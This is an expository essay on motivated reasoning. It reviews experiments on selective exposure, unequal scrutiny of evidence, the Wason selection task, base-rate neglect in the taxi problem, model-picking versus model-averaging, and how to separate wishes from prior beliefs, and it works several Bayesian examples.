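These averages are hard to interpret because a person with a directional goal may have good reasons to seek out opposing evidence. Two experiments in the meta-analysis, by Canon (1964) and Freedman (1965), show how much people's preferences depend on how they plan to use the information. Some participants expected to debate an issue, and others to write an essay supporting their own view. Positive numbers in the table indicate a preference for agreeable information, and negative numbers a preference for opposing information.

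| Study and participants | Expected a debate | Expected to write an essay |
|---|---|---|
| Canon, high confidence | −0.55 | 0.32 |
| Canon, low confidence | 0.23 | 1.14 |
| Freedman, high confidence | −0.27 | 0.34 |
| Freedman, low confidence | −0.29 | 0.35 |

In every row, people who expected a debate were more interested in the opposing side. Not every study found this, but across the meta-analysis people preferred opposing information when it was useful for a current goal. Hart and colleagues treat this as evidence for accuracy goals, since people chose the most useful information whether or not it supported their views. That interpretation is doubtful for debates. A debater who studies her opponent's arguments wants to know accurately what they are, but she may not intend to let them change her mind.

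People may also choose opposing arguments that are easy to dismiss. In a 1969 experiment by Lowin, participants choosing among material from experts preferred their own side, by 0.52 or 0.64 depending on how confident they were. When the material came from novices, they preferred the other side, by 0.50 or 0.18. Someone who reads a lot of weak opposing arguments may look open-minded and sincerely feel she has given the other side a fair hearing.

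A directional goal can therefore lead people either to avoid opposing evidence or to study it closely, and a weak average preference may conceal strong motives with opposing effects. This means that a weak average does not refute the theory, but also that a strong one supports it less. Hutmacher and colleagues give the example of highly prejudiced people, who pay close attention to information that contradicts a stereotype so that they can explain it away. Such people would look fair if we counted what they read or remembered, and their bias would show only in how they judged the evidence.

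## Medical tests and death-penalty research: unequal scrutiny of evidence

In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez published three experiments on how people treat welcome and unwelcome evidence. In the best known, participants tested themselves for an enzyme deficiency that supposedly made pancreatic disorders more likely. The deficiency was fictitious, and the test strip was a piece of yellow construction paper that could not change colour. The experimenters told some participants that no colour change meant they were healthy, and told others that it meant they had the deficiency.

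According to Everyday Psych's *Facts*, participants had up to five minutes alone with the strip and a dish of their own saliva. Most of those for whom yellow was good news dipped the strip once and waited for the experimenter to return. Those for whom it was bad news put the strip directly on their tongues, shook it, wiped it, blew on it and dipped it again, in some cases up to 12 times. A few pocketed spare strips to repeat the test at home. In a summary that appears in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert adds that people who hoped for a change stared at the strip much longer before accepting the result.

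Ditto and Lopez also found that people with a bad result listed more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the test, and rated the test as less accurate. In two earlier experiments with a fictitious deficiency, which Kunda reviews, people told they had the deficiency thought it less serious, and the test less accurate, than people told they did not.

### Testing until the answer changes

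One explanation is that people stop testing as soon as they get a welcome result, and otherwise continue until the result changes or they run out of ideas. Another of the 1992 experiments fits this explanation. Participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards, each with one piece of unflattering information, and could stop once they had reached a firm conclusion. According to Gilbert, participants who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept turning over cards in search of something good.

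Retesting after a bad result is often sensible, because tests can be wrong. The bias comes from accepting a good result without the same check. Suppose that a test misses 10% of people who have a condition and wrongly flags 5% of people who don't. A single clear result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, in favour of being healthy. Suppose also that a woman keeps testing until she gets a clear result, up to 12 times. If she has the condition and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 12 tests misses it is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. If she is healthy, she is almost certain to get a clear result within 12 tests. For friends who know only that she eventually got one, the likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.72, or about 1.4.

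The woman knows more than her friends. If two tests flagged the condition before the third cleared her, the three results together favour illness by about 34 to 1. But if she blames the first two on faulty strips, she will give full weight to the third, which favours her being healthy by 9.5 to 1.

People who test themselves in ordinary life may not distrust bad news so much. *How do people respond to self-test results?* reports a survey of people who had used medical self-tests. Of the 411 who got a normal result, 78.1% had confidence in it, compared with 81.4% of the 108 who got an abnormal one. People who choose to take a test may already suspect that something is wrong, which would make an abnormal result less of a shock. Their confidence in a result also doesn't show how carefully they checked it before trusting it. Still, these figures don't suggest that people generally refuse to believe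 unwelcome test results.

### The death-penalty experiment

Thirteen years before the test-strip experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had looked for the same imbalance in how people judge research. They recruited supporters and opponents of the death penalty and showed each person two studies, one concluding that it deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they introduced the death penalty, while the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The experimenters varied which method produced which conclusion, so that neither side had more reason than the other to prefer one method.

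Participants were more critical of the method behind the unwelcome conclusion. They complained that the sample was too small or not random, or that the researchers had failed to control for other important variables. These can all be good reasons to doubt a study, and participants probably felt they were applying ordinary scientific standards. In a sense they were, but which standards they applied depended on the study's conclusion. Having dismissed one study and accepted the other, they ended up with more extreme views than they started with.

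Accounts of the experiment often leave out an earlier stage, when participants had learned the result of a single study but had not yet received a list of criticisms of it. Kunda notes that the result swayed all of them at that point, whatever their initial attitudes. Opponents of the death penalty became less opposed if they had read that it deters murder, and supporters became less supportive if they had read that it does not. They resisted unwelcome evidence only once they had objections to it. Kunda concluded that people accept unwelcome evidence when they have no answer to it, but reject it whenever they can find one.

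Thomas Gilovich found a similar pattern in a 1983 study of sports fans. Fans of a team that had just lost became less confident in it, unless the researcher reminded them of a fluke that might have decided the game. The reminder restored their belief that the team would win a rematch. It had hardly any effect on fans of the winning team, who could have used the same fluke to question the win.

If ready-made objections matter this much, readers who don't want to accept a study's conclusion should be less persuaded by it in a field where experts have published criticisms of every method. The 1979 experiment cannot show how well people find such criticisms on their own, because the experimenters supplied them.

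### Do people become more extreme?

Later researchers have confirmed the unequal ratings more consistently than the shift to more extreme views. The 1984 experiment on instructions to be unbiased produced the same unequal ratings. Edwards and Smith (1996) described it as widely accepted that prior beliefs affect how closely people scrutinise information. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) extended the finding to arguments about affirmative action and gun control. Participants argued against opposing arguments and accepted supporting ones uncritically. Their views also became more extreme, especially among those who knew most about politics.

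Other experiments have found no such movement. In a 1993 study by Miller and colleagues, people said their views on the death penalty had become more extreme after reading the evidence, but comparing their attitudes before and after did not reliably show this. Guess and Coppock later ran three survey experiments, one of them on the death penalty, and found no evidence that unwelcome information pushes people further the other way.

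The safest conclusion is that people discount unwelcome research, and that their views become more extreme only in some circumstances, if at all. Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011) point out in *Wishful Thinking* that it is also unsettled whether people discount such research because of what they want or what they already believe.

### Coffee drinkers and medical research

In 1987, Kunda tried to separate people threatened by a claim from people who merely found it surprising. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men who consumed a lot had presumably heard the same things about caffeine, but the article did not threaten them, and they found it as convincing as other men did. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the health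 risks as serious.

Sherman and Kunda followed this in 1989 with an experiment on how readers reach such verdicts. Participants read a detailed description of a study on caffeine and a serious disease. In one version, caffeine made the disease progress faster, which threatened people who consumed a lot of it. In the other, caffeine slowed the disease, which threatened people who consumed little and so missed the protection. The threatened readers were less persuaded in both cases.

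When asked to list the strengths of the research, the threatened readers listed fewer. They also rated the methods lower on many points, including the sample size, the trustworthiness of self-reports and even the prestige of the research institution. The experimenters had not given them any criticisms, so this experiment partly addresses a limitation of the death-penalty experiment.

The threatened readers could still tell the strong parts of the method from the weak parts, and they rated the strong parts as strong, though less so than other readers did. Readers would have to admit to being unfair if they condemned an obviously good method, but by lowering each rating a little, they can end up unconvinced by the whole study without making any single judgment that looks unreasonable.

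This finding may help explain why research on persuasion had seemed to show that personal involvement makes people more objective. In a typical experiment, Petty and Cacioppo (1979) gave students arguments for an unwelcome policy. Students who expected the policy to affect them were more persuaded by strong arguments, and less persuaded by weak ones, than students who didn't. The first group seemed to have a pure accuracy goal, but Kunda replied that they might still have rated the strong arguments lower than equally strong arguments for a policy they liked. The experiments could not detect such a bias because they included only unwelcome policies.

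Howard-Pitney, Borgida and Omoto (1986) did include arguments on both sides, in a study of opinions about raising the drinking age to 21. The people who cared most about the issue thought harder about all the arguments, but a larger share of their thoughts about the opposing arguments was unfavourable. They had also started with more extreme opinions than the others, so the result is only suggestive.

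### "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?"

Gilovich suggested in a 1991 book that people ask "Can I believe this?" about claims they like and "Must I believe this?" about claims they dislike. They can answer yes to the first question if there is some supporting evidence, and no to the second if the evidence has any serious flaw. Since nearly every claim has some evidence in its favour and nearly every body of evidence has some flaw, people can often reach the answer they want.

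Neither standard is unreasonable in itself. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, compare them to the standards of American courts. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court requires only that the claim be more likely true than not. One court could therefore acquit O. J. Simpson and another find against him on much the same evidence. But courts choose the standard by the type of case, before anyone presents the evidence, whereas a motivated reasoner chooses it according to whether they want to believe the conclusion.

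People may even endorse these standards openly. In other experiments that Dawson and colleagues describe, participants chose which standard of evidence should decide a factual question. Those who wanted to reject the claim preferred a paraphrase of "Must I believe this?", while those who wanted to accept it preferred one of "Can I believe this?".

People can apply different standards of proof to a claim and still agree on how likely it is. Two people could both give it a 70% probability, for example, while one calls it established and the other calls it unproven. But a person who only needs to find some support will probably stop looking sooner than a person who hopes to find a flaw. If so, they will have seen different evidence, and their estimates will differ too.

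### When a wish improves reasoning

Dawson and colleagues realised that asking "Must I believe this?" should help people solve a logic problem that most get wrong. In the Wason selection task, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Turning over the 4 can't test the rule, which allows any letter with an even number.

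Only about 20% of people solve the task in a typical study. Many choose the 4 or leave out the 7, apparently because they look for cards that could fit the rule rather than break it. Offering people money makes them try harder, but most still fail. This agrees with Kunda's view that an accuracy goal does little for people who don't recognise the better strategy.

In the first experiment, 44 students at Cornell University answered 24 questions about how strong and changeable their emotions were, and learned whether they scored high or low. They then read about a study of monks and rabbis. Some students were given the rule that everyone in the study with high scores had died early, and others the rule that everyone with low scores had. They saw four cards, representing people with a high score, a low score, an early death and a late death, and had to choose two to test the rule.

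Most people overlook the card for a late death. Of the students whose own personality type the rule linked to early death, 46% chose the correct pair of cards, compared with 10% of the others. Both groups saw the same cards, and the rules differed only in which personality type they linked to early death.

The second experiment used stereotypes the participants had suggested themselves, such as "All Asian Americans are smart". This time, the 80 participants could choose as many cards as they liked. The table shows how many of them solved the task, with the number of people in each group in brackets.

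| Stereotype | About the participant's own group | About another group |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 52% (31) | 16% (25) |
| Positive | 14% (14) | 20% (10) |

People know more about stereotypes of their own group, but this familiarity did not help them test the positive ones. Only 14 people tested a positive stereotype about their own group, so this comparison is weak. The main result is more secure, because two experiments with different materials both found that people were much better at testing a rule they had a personal reason to reject. In an earlier experiment by Fiedler and Hertel, instructions to disprove a rule and hints that it might be false raised the success rate only to about 35%.

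Dawson and colleagues thought that the threatened participants had looked where an exception might be because they believed the rule could not be right. They did not think these participants had become better at logic or would do better on the next abstract problem. Such scepticism does not always protect a belief. In the group's other experiments, people who disliked a claim examined the evidence carefully and accepted it if it was solid. In these cases, people reasoned better about the unwelcome claim than about the welcome one, and their wishes would have done much less harm if they had been as suspicious of the welcome claim.

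### Finding real errors on one side only

A person who checks only the unwelcome evidence for errors can end up with a large bias, even if every error they find is real.

Suppose 20 independent studies have tested whether speed cameras reduce accidents. Ten conclude that they do, and ten that they don't. A sound study is twice as likely to reach the right conclusion as the wrong one, so it has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of its conclusion. A flawed study is equally likely to reach either conclusion, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Four of the ten studies on each side are flawed.

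The official who introduced the cameras reviews this research, starting from even odds. She discards any study in which she finds a flaw and takes the rest at face value. The table shows her final odds, depending on which studies she checks.

| Studies checked | Favourable studies left | Unfavourable studies left | Odds that cameras work | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
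| All | 6 | 6 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Unfavourable only | 10 | 6 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

If she checks only the unfavourable studies, she removes four of them. Each removal doubles her odds that cameras work, so together they add 4 × ln 2, or 2.77, to her log-odds. A colleague reviewing her work would confirm that all four studies were flawed and would find nothing to correct unless he asked how many favourable studies she had checked. If she were less skilled and found only two of the four flaws, she would reach odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, which is closer to the right answer.

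Most of the bias comes from treating the unchecked favourable studies as though they had passed her check. She could avoid it without checking any more studies if she remembered that she had not checked these. Each has a 40% chance of being flawed, so it reaches the right conclusion with probability 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2, or 0.6. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, instead of 2. Ten such studies multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The six unfavourable studies that passed her check still have a likelihood ratio of 2 each, so they divide the odds by 2⁶, or 64. She would end up at about 47%.

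People seem to miss at least one kind of error more often when it flatters them. In an experiment in *Motivated Mislearning* (Bolte and Fan, 2022), participants received signals about how well they had done on an intelligence test. Two identical signals might have come from the same source, in which case the second added no information. Participants generally underestimated how likely this was, and significantly more so when the signals were good news.

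Scientists can also check evidence unequally, as Taber and Lodge observe. In principle, their colleagues should correct for this. MacCoun (1998) cites the sociologist Robert Merton's norm of organised scepticism, under which the scientific community should scrutinise new findings strictly. A community can do this even if its members check only the results they dislike, as long as different members dislike different results. An opponent of speed cameras would look for flaws in the ten studies that the official had not checked. If everyone with the skill to check the studies wanted the cameras to work, those flaws would probably go unnoticed.

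## The taxi problem and competing models: choosing the rule of inference

People can check every piece of evidence with the same care and still disagree about how to combine it. Kunda thought that wishes can also affect which inferential rule people choose. Testing this requires a problem in which two rules give clearly different answers. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised a suitable one about taxis in 1972.

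### A witness and a base rate

In a city, 85% of the taxis are blue and 15% are green. One night, a taxi causes an accident and drives away, and a witness says that it was green. A court tests the witness in similar light. She names each colour correctly 80% of the time and mistakes it for the other 20% of the time. How likely is it that the taxi was green?

Most people say 80%, but Bayes' rule gives 41%. The prior odds that the taxi was green are 15 to 85. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.20, or 4, because the witness is four times as likely to say "green" when a taxi is green as when it is blue. So:

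posterior odds = 15/85 × 0.80/0.20 = 12/17

Odds of 12 to 17 correspond to a probability of 12/29, or 41%. Counting gives the same answer. Suppose the witness sees 100 taxis, 15 green and 85 blue. She correctly calls 12 of the green ones green and wrongly calls 17 of the blue ones green, so she is right 12 of the 29 times she says "green". In log-odds, the prior is −1.73 and her statement adds 1.39, which gives −0.35, so the taxi is still more likely to have been blue.

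Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, gave the problem to 52 people. The median answer was 80%, which was also the most common answer, given by 36% of them. Only about 10% of the answers were near 41%. About 350 people answered variations of the problem, in which researchers described the witness first, changed the percentages or replaced them with phrases such as "most of the cabs". The typical answer still depended on the witness alone.

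The witness is right 80% of the time overall, which makes 80% a tempting answer, but her accuracy depends on which colour she names. Because most taxis are blue, she is right 96% of the time when she says "blue" (68 times out of 71) but only 41% of the time when she says "green". Since we know which colour she named, we should use the figure for that colour instead of the overall average.

The 15% is a base rate, a figure for how common something is before anyone looks at the particular case. Bar-Hillel concluded that people ignore it because they think a fact about the city's taxis in general is irrelevant to this taxi. In a 1976 study by Lyon and Slovic, people chose between arguments that only the base rate mattered, that only the witness mattered, and that both did. Half of them chose the witness alone, even though they had just read the correct argument. More effort would probably not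 have helped them, because they did not recognise the better rule when they saw it.

### Is 41% the only defensible answer?

In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, Koehler (1996) argues that psychologists have exaggerated this error. Koehler reads the research as showing that people almost always give base rates some weight, and give them more when they have learned the rates from experience or when the rates are reliable and more informative than the details of the case. If so, the typical answer to the taxi problem shows how people treat a percentage in a short puzzle, and they may do better elsewhere.

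Koehler also argues that few real problems fit Bayes' rule so neatly that only one answer is correct. The calculation above assumes that 15% of the taxis that could have caused the accident were green. But if the green company works mostly at night and ran 30% of the taxis on the road at the time of the accident, the odds are 30/70 × 4, or 12 to 7, which is a probability of 63%. If it ran half of them, the answer is 80% after all. Three people could apply Bayes' rule correctly and reach 41%, 63% and 80% if each counted a different group of taxis.

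Someone who wants a particular answer can therefore choose whether to use a base rate and which one, and both choices can look reasonable. Bar-Hillel notes that courts are often reluctant to admit base rates as evidence, commonly on the grounds that they are irrelevant. A lawyer can find respectable support for leaving out the share of green taxis or for insisting on including it. Forecasters who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe have a similar choice of rules.

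### Arguing for the green company

Ginossar and Trope used the taxi problem in 1987 to test whether a goal affects which rule of inference people choose. In Kunda's account, people typically ignored the base rate when they simply estimated the probability. When asked to answer as though they were the green company's lawyer, they used the base rate and gave considerably lower estimates when it was low. A lawyer for the green company would want the taxi to have been blue, and the base rate supports that conclusion.

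As in the card-selection task, a directional goal led people to a better method than they would otherwise have used. But playing a lawyer is a weak substitute for wanting something to be true. Lawyers look for arguments that help their client whether or not they believe them, so the participants may have reported what they would say in court rather than what they believed. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a goal can help people find a rule than that a goal changes their beliefs.

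Kunda raised a different doubt, that the role may have made people think harder without making their thinking more one-sided. They would then have found the base rate because it was relevant, and it happened to help their client. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling some of the lawyers that 85% of the city's taxis are green.

| Share of green taxis | Answer without the base rate | Answer with the base rate |
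|---|---|---|
| 15% | 80% | 41% |
| 85% | 80% | 96% |

Lawyers who look only for rules that help their case would use the base rate when it is 15% and ignore it when it is 85%, so they would answer 41% and 80%. Lawyers who just think harder would use the base rate in both cases and answer 41% and 96%. Kunda could not tell from the results which the participants had done. Another test would be to give people opposite goals, such as representing the blue company or the green one, and see whether they choose different rules of equal complexity.

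The explanation that people just thought harder is plausible, because goals can affect the use of rules even when nobody prefers a particular answer. *Automatic and Controlled Components of Judgment and Decision Making* (Ferreira, Garcia-Marques and colleagues, 2006) used problems like this one. Psychologists have interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. One interviewee, Dan, likes carpentry and mathematical puzzles. The description suggests an engineer, but the numbers suggest a lawyer. Another version has 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, so both clues suggest an engineer.

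Comparing the two versions gives an estimate of how many people deliberately use the numbers. If 80% answer "engineer" when the clues agree and 50% do when they conflict, the estimate is the difference, 30%. The method assumes that the other 70% go by intuition, so 50/70, or 71%, of them find Dan more like an engineer. Ferreira and colleagues asked some participants to answer intuitively and others to answer rationally. Their results supported the view that such instructions change how much people deliberately use rules but not their intuitive responses. Playing a lawyer could have had the same effect as being asked to answer rationally.

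### How many competitions to watch

Sanitioso and Kunda studied a different rule, that a large sample predicts better than a small one. Their participants had to decide how many athletic competitions to watch before predicting how the athletes would rank at the end of the season. Some expected watching each competition to take a lot of effort, and others expected it to take little. All of them then judged how well the athletes' final scores could be predicted from a single competition and from several combined.

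Only those who expected a lot of effort judged that several competitions would predict better than one, although people who want to avoid work might be expected to deny that large samples help. Kunda attributes this to their wish to believe that a small sample would be enough, which is easier to believe if each extra competition helps a great deal. Suppose one competition allows 50% accuracy and a participant wants 80%. She needs to watch four competitions in total if each further one adds 10 points, but 16 if each adds only 2.

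One weakness in this argument is that a participant who wanted to save effort could also have decided that one competition is as good as ten and watched only one. The goal did not clearly favour the rule people used, so it is harder to conclude that they chose it because it was useful to them. Kunda also acknowledged that people facing a lot of effort may simply have thought more carefully about how much they needed to watch. The study did not measure how hard the other group had thought.

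Prior beliefs are unlikely to explain the results of either this study or the one with the lawyers, because participants were randomly assigned and the instructions contained no information about the taxi or the athletes that could account for the results. Both studies therefore suggest that goals affect which rules people use, though neither shows that people search for rules in a biased way.

### Two models of the same evidence

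The taxi problem gives the witness's accuracy as a fact. Outside such puzzles, people often disagree about how a piece of evidence came about and therefore about what it means. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) uses "model" to mean an account of how the evidence came about. A model specifies how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true and how likely if it were false.

Suppose a country withdraws its troops from a border. An analyst across the border starts with a 50% probability that the country wants peace (X) and a 50% probability that it plans an attack (Y). She also starts with two models that she considers equally likely. In model A, countries usually withdraw troops because they want peace, while in model B they usually do so to put their neighbours off guard.

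| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a withdrawal if the country wants peace (X) | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Probability of a withdrawal if it plans an attack (Y) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Average of the two (fit) | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Resulting probability of peace | 67% | 27% |

A model's fit is the probability it assigned to what happened. Because peace and attack are equally likely beforehand, fit is the average of the first two rows, and it is slightly higher for Model A.

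The analyst can follow one of two rules. She can average the models, weighting each in proportion to its fit. Model A then gets a weight of 52% and model B one of 48%, so the probability of peace is 0.52 × 67% + 0.48 × 27%, or about 48%. Bayes' rule requires averaging when both models may be right. Or she can use only the model that fits better, model A, which gives 67%.

Suppose also that the analyst has spent her career warning of an attack and would like to be proved right. Qiao represents such a wish as a number that multiplies the probability of the evidence given the outcome the person prefers. If the number is 1.2, a withdrawal given an attack seems to her 1.2 times as likely as it is under each model. This changes both what each model implies about an attack and how well the model seems to fit the evidence.

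| Strength of the wish | Apparent fit of A | Apparent fit of B | Probability of peace if she picks a model | Probability of peace if she averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no wish) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 67% | 48% |
| 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 63% | 43% |
| 1.3 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 22% | 41% |

Model B overtakes model A between strengths of 1.2 and 1.3. Over that range, the analyst's probability of peace falls from 63% to 22% if she picks one model, but by only two percentage points if she averages the two.

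The difference arises because someone who picks a model gives it all the weight, however small its advantage. A small change in fit can then move model B's weight from 0% to 100%. With averaging, the weight changes gradually, and a wish of strength 1.3 raises model B's weight only from 48% to 50%. In log-odds, that wish moves someone who averages by 0.26 towards an attack. It moves someone who picks by the same 0.26, plus another 1.67 from the change of model.

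The wish can be this weak because the models fit almost equally well. Model B gives the withdrawal a probability 0.4 higher than model A does if the country plans an attack, but 0.5 lower if it wants peace. The wish has to outweigh this difference, so the preferred model changes at a strength of 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. If model B had given the withdrawal a probability of only 0.6 under a planned attack, its advantage would have been 0.2 and the wish would have needed a strength of 2.5.

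The change is also easy to justify, because the analyst can truthfully say that model B explains the withdrawal almost as well as model A. The plausibility constraint therefore does little to limit her choice.

The example also bears on the question Kunda left open, whether a stronger wish produces a larger bias. The bias grows steadily with the wish in someone who averages the models, but in someone who picks one, a wish may have little effect until it is strong enough to change the choice of model, when its effect becomes very large. The effect also depends on the direction of the wish. If the analyst had hoped for peace, model A would already have suited her, and a wish of strength 1.3 would only have raised her probability of peace from 67% to 72%.

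### Paying people to prefer one urn

Qiao tested these ideas with 193 students at Purdue University. On a screen, they saw two carts, each with an urn X and an urn Y containing purple and orange balls. The computer chose X or Y with a displayed probability, chose a cart by tossing a coin, and drew a ball. Participants saw only the ball's colour and estimated the probability that it had come from an urn X. The urns represented the two possible states of the world, the colours represented the signals, and the carts represented the models.

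Each participant completed 27 rounds in which both urns paid 5 tokens and 27 in which X paid 25 tokens and Y paid 5. The order of the two sets was random. At 150 tokens to the dollar, the incentive to prefer X was worth about 13 cents a round. Participants could also win 80 tokens in each round, and more accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning, so they had an accuracy goal throughout.

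When X paid more, participants raised their estimates for X by 1.7 percentage points on average. The shift was small but unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The payments contained no information about which urn the computer had chosen, and the participants had no self-image to protect. Risk-averse participants might even have lowered their estimates for X, to have a better chance of winning the accuracy prize when Y came up.

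Qiao then used the rounds with equal payments to work out which rule each person followed. Qiao classified 132 people as averaging the models and 33 as picking the best-fitting one. The other 28 mostly repeated the probability they had seen before the draw. The higher payment for X shifted estimates by 0.5 points among those who averaged, which could easily be chance, and by 8.4 points among those who picked. People's scores on eight reasoning tasks did not significantly predict which of these two rules they used.

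One of the nine problems in the experiment gives an example of such a shift. In the first cart, 14 of the 20 balls in urn X were purple, as were 5 of the 20 in urn Y. In the second cart, the numbers were 7 and 17. Both urns were equally likely. After a purple ball is drawn, the second cart fits better and implies a 29% probability of X. The first cart implies 74%, and averaging over the carts gives 49%. When the payments were equal, seven participants gave answers close to those implied by the second cart. When X paid more, six of them moved close to the answers implied by the first cart, and none moved to the average.

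The figure of 8.4 points may still be too high. In seven of the nine problems, the better-fitting cart made X less likely than averaging did, so the classification put people in the picking group partly because they had given low estimates for X when the payments were equal. If some of those low estimates were slips, the same people would have given higher estimates in the other rounds even without wishing for X. They would also have done so if unequal payments had merely made them think harder and start averaging, which is a version of Kunda's alternative explanation.

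The six people who changed carts count against both possibilities. Their estimates went well past the average, and slips alone would seldom have moved so many people. Qiao estimates that people who pick a cart mistake the worse-fitting one for the better one after about 27% of draws in this problem. But this evidence comes from only six people in one problem, and the experiment recorded their estimates, not which cart they had in mind.

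Qiao also predicted that people who pick a model would shift more as the two carts' fits converged, since a weaker wish would then be enough to change their choice. In the seven problems where a change of cart could raise the estimate for X, the shift was about 2.7 points larger for each 0.1 narrowing of the gap in fit. This trend was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not confirm the part of the theory that best explains the jump. It had little power to do so, with only 33 people in the group. Only those with a wish of intermediate strength could produce the predicted pattern, since people with a very strong wish would change carts in every problem and people with a very weak one in none.

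The number of people who pick a model is uncertain as well. The main classification assumes that everyone makes errors of similar size. When Qiao allowed error size to differ between the groups, the picking group grew from 33 people to 63, and the shifts became 4.9 points for those who picked and 0.1 for those who averaged. The difference between the groups remained significant.

How the models are presented may also matter. Qiao cites a 2025 experiment by Aina and Schneider in which participants could see what each of two models implied, and the most common rule was to rely entirely on the better-fitting one. Qiao's participants had to work out the implications themselves, and most averaged across the models. If seeing each model's conclusion encourages people to pick one, a debate in which each side presents its own explanation and figure could make these jumps more common.

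## Trust in news sources: separating wishes from prior beliefs

Qiao's participants had no opinion about the urns before the experiment, but people who read political news usually already have opinions about politics and want them to be right. A Republican who reads that crime rose under President Obama may trust the report because he wants it to be true, or because it fits what he already thought. Critics of motivated reasoning theory argue that prior beliefs alone could produce much of what psychologists attribute to wishes. The same doubt applies to AI researchers whose risk estimates suit their careers.

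### How a fair reader can look biased

Bayes' rule applies to sources as well as to claims. Suppose a woman thinks an unfamiliar newspaper is equally likely to be reliable, getting 90% of its facts right, or useless, getting 50% right. The paper reports that a new tax has reduced smoking, which she already thought 80% likely. The chance that a reliable paper would report this is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, compared with 50% for a useless one. Her trust in the paper should therefore rise from 50% to 0.74/(0.74 + 0.50), or 60%. If the paper had reported that the tax failed, her trust should have fallen to 0.26/(0.26 + 0.50), or 34%.

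A man who thought the tax had probably failed should react the opposite way. Each of them trusts the paper more when its reporting matches what they already believed, even if neither cares about the tax. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty showed the same pattern in the 1979 study. Druckman and McGrath (2019) call this a problem of observational equivalence, in which two different processes lead to the same observations.

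Asking people what they believed beforehand is not enough to separate wishes from prior beliefs. Little and Nunnari (2025) explain why in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, building on an earlier formal treatment by Little. Suppose a reader's confidence in a claim rises from 50% to 60% after she reads an article. Her odds rise from 1 to 1.5, so she treated the article as having a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A researcher would have to know the correct ratio to call this biased, and nobody knows it for most real articles.

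In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) apply the objection to two standard experimental designs. In one, experimenters describe identical methods but change the study's conclusion. In the other, they attribute identical information to either a friendly or a hostile political source. Neither design isolates participants' motives, even with random assignment, because changing the conclusion also changes how well it fits what participants already believe, and changing the source also changes what they can reasonably infer. For example, a voter who sincerely thinks her party usually supports good policies should treat its endorsement as evidence that a policy is good.

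The critics do not conclude that wishes have no effect on reasoning. Their objection also applies only weakly to experiments that give randomly chosen people a new wish, such as those on extraversion, but those experiments provide little evidence about long-held loyalties.

### Wishes and beliefs in one network

Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, offer a different explanation called coherence-based reasoning. They represent a judgment as a network of connected ideas, each with an activation level that reflects how strongly the person holds it. Ideas that fit together strengthen each other, and ideas that conflict weaken each other. Activation spreads back and forth until the network settles into a stable state. The emerging conclusion therefore changes how the person sees the evidence that is shaping it.

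The simulation modelled a supporter of the death penalty in the 1979 study. Every idea started with an activation of 0.01, and the supporter's existing attitude received constant additional input. After the network settled, the belief that the death penalty deters murder had an activation of 0.72, and the idea that the favourable study was well conducted had an activation of 0.28. The corresponding ideas on the other side settled at −0.72 and −0.28. The simulation matches the real supporters well but the real opponents less well, because the opponents were roughly neutral about the quality of the study on their own side.

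A strong wish and a strong belief can have the same effect in such a network. If the constant input had gone to the belief in deterrence instead of the attitude, the ideas would probably have settled into much the same pattern. The simulation therefore cannot show whether supporters were protecting a wish or a belief. Simon and Read do not regard this as a weakness, because they think both kinds of bias come from the same process. Oeberst and Imhoff (2023) go further and argue that prior beliefs can explain many biases without any motive. Simon and Read reply that some of the beliefs in that account, such as "I am good", plainly reflect motives.

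Unlike a Bayesian, a person who reasons in this way can be swayed by irrelevant facts. In an experiment that Simon and Read describe, participants judged whether a student was guilty of misconduct. Some learned that a drunk driver had killed the student's brother some months earlier. These participants were less inclined to find the student guilty, and they interpreted all the evidence more leniently. The brother's death was not evidence of innocence, so prior beliefs and Bayes' rule cannot easily explain the difference. However, sympathy may have made participants want the student to be innocent, so Kunda's theory would also predict this result.

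### Measuring beliefs and wishes separately

Celniker and Ditto (2024) tried to measure the influence of wishes and prior beliefs directly. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, participants first stated whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it. They then rated the methods of an invented study of the policy. Some participants knew the study's result and others did not.

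A rating of a study's quality has no correct value. Ratings by people who did not know the result partly solve this problem by providing a benchmark, since these people could not tell which side the study helped. Celniker and Ditto found that beliefs and wishes both contributed to biased judgments.

The experiment does not fully separate wishes from prior beliefs. Participants may have believed that a policy worked because they wanted it to, or supported it because they believed that it worked. Measurement error can also make wishes seem to matter more than they do. If a participant's answer measures her belief imperfectly, the measure of her wish will pick up part of that belief.

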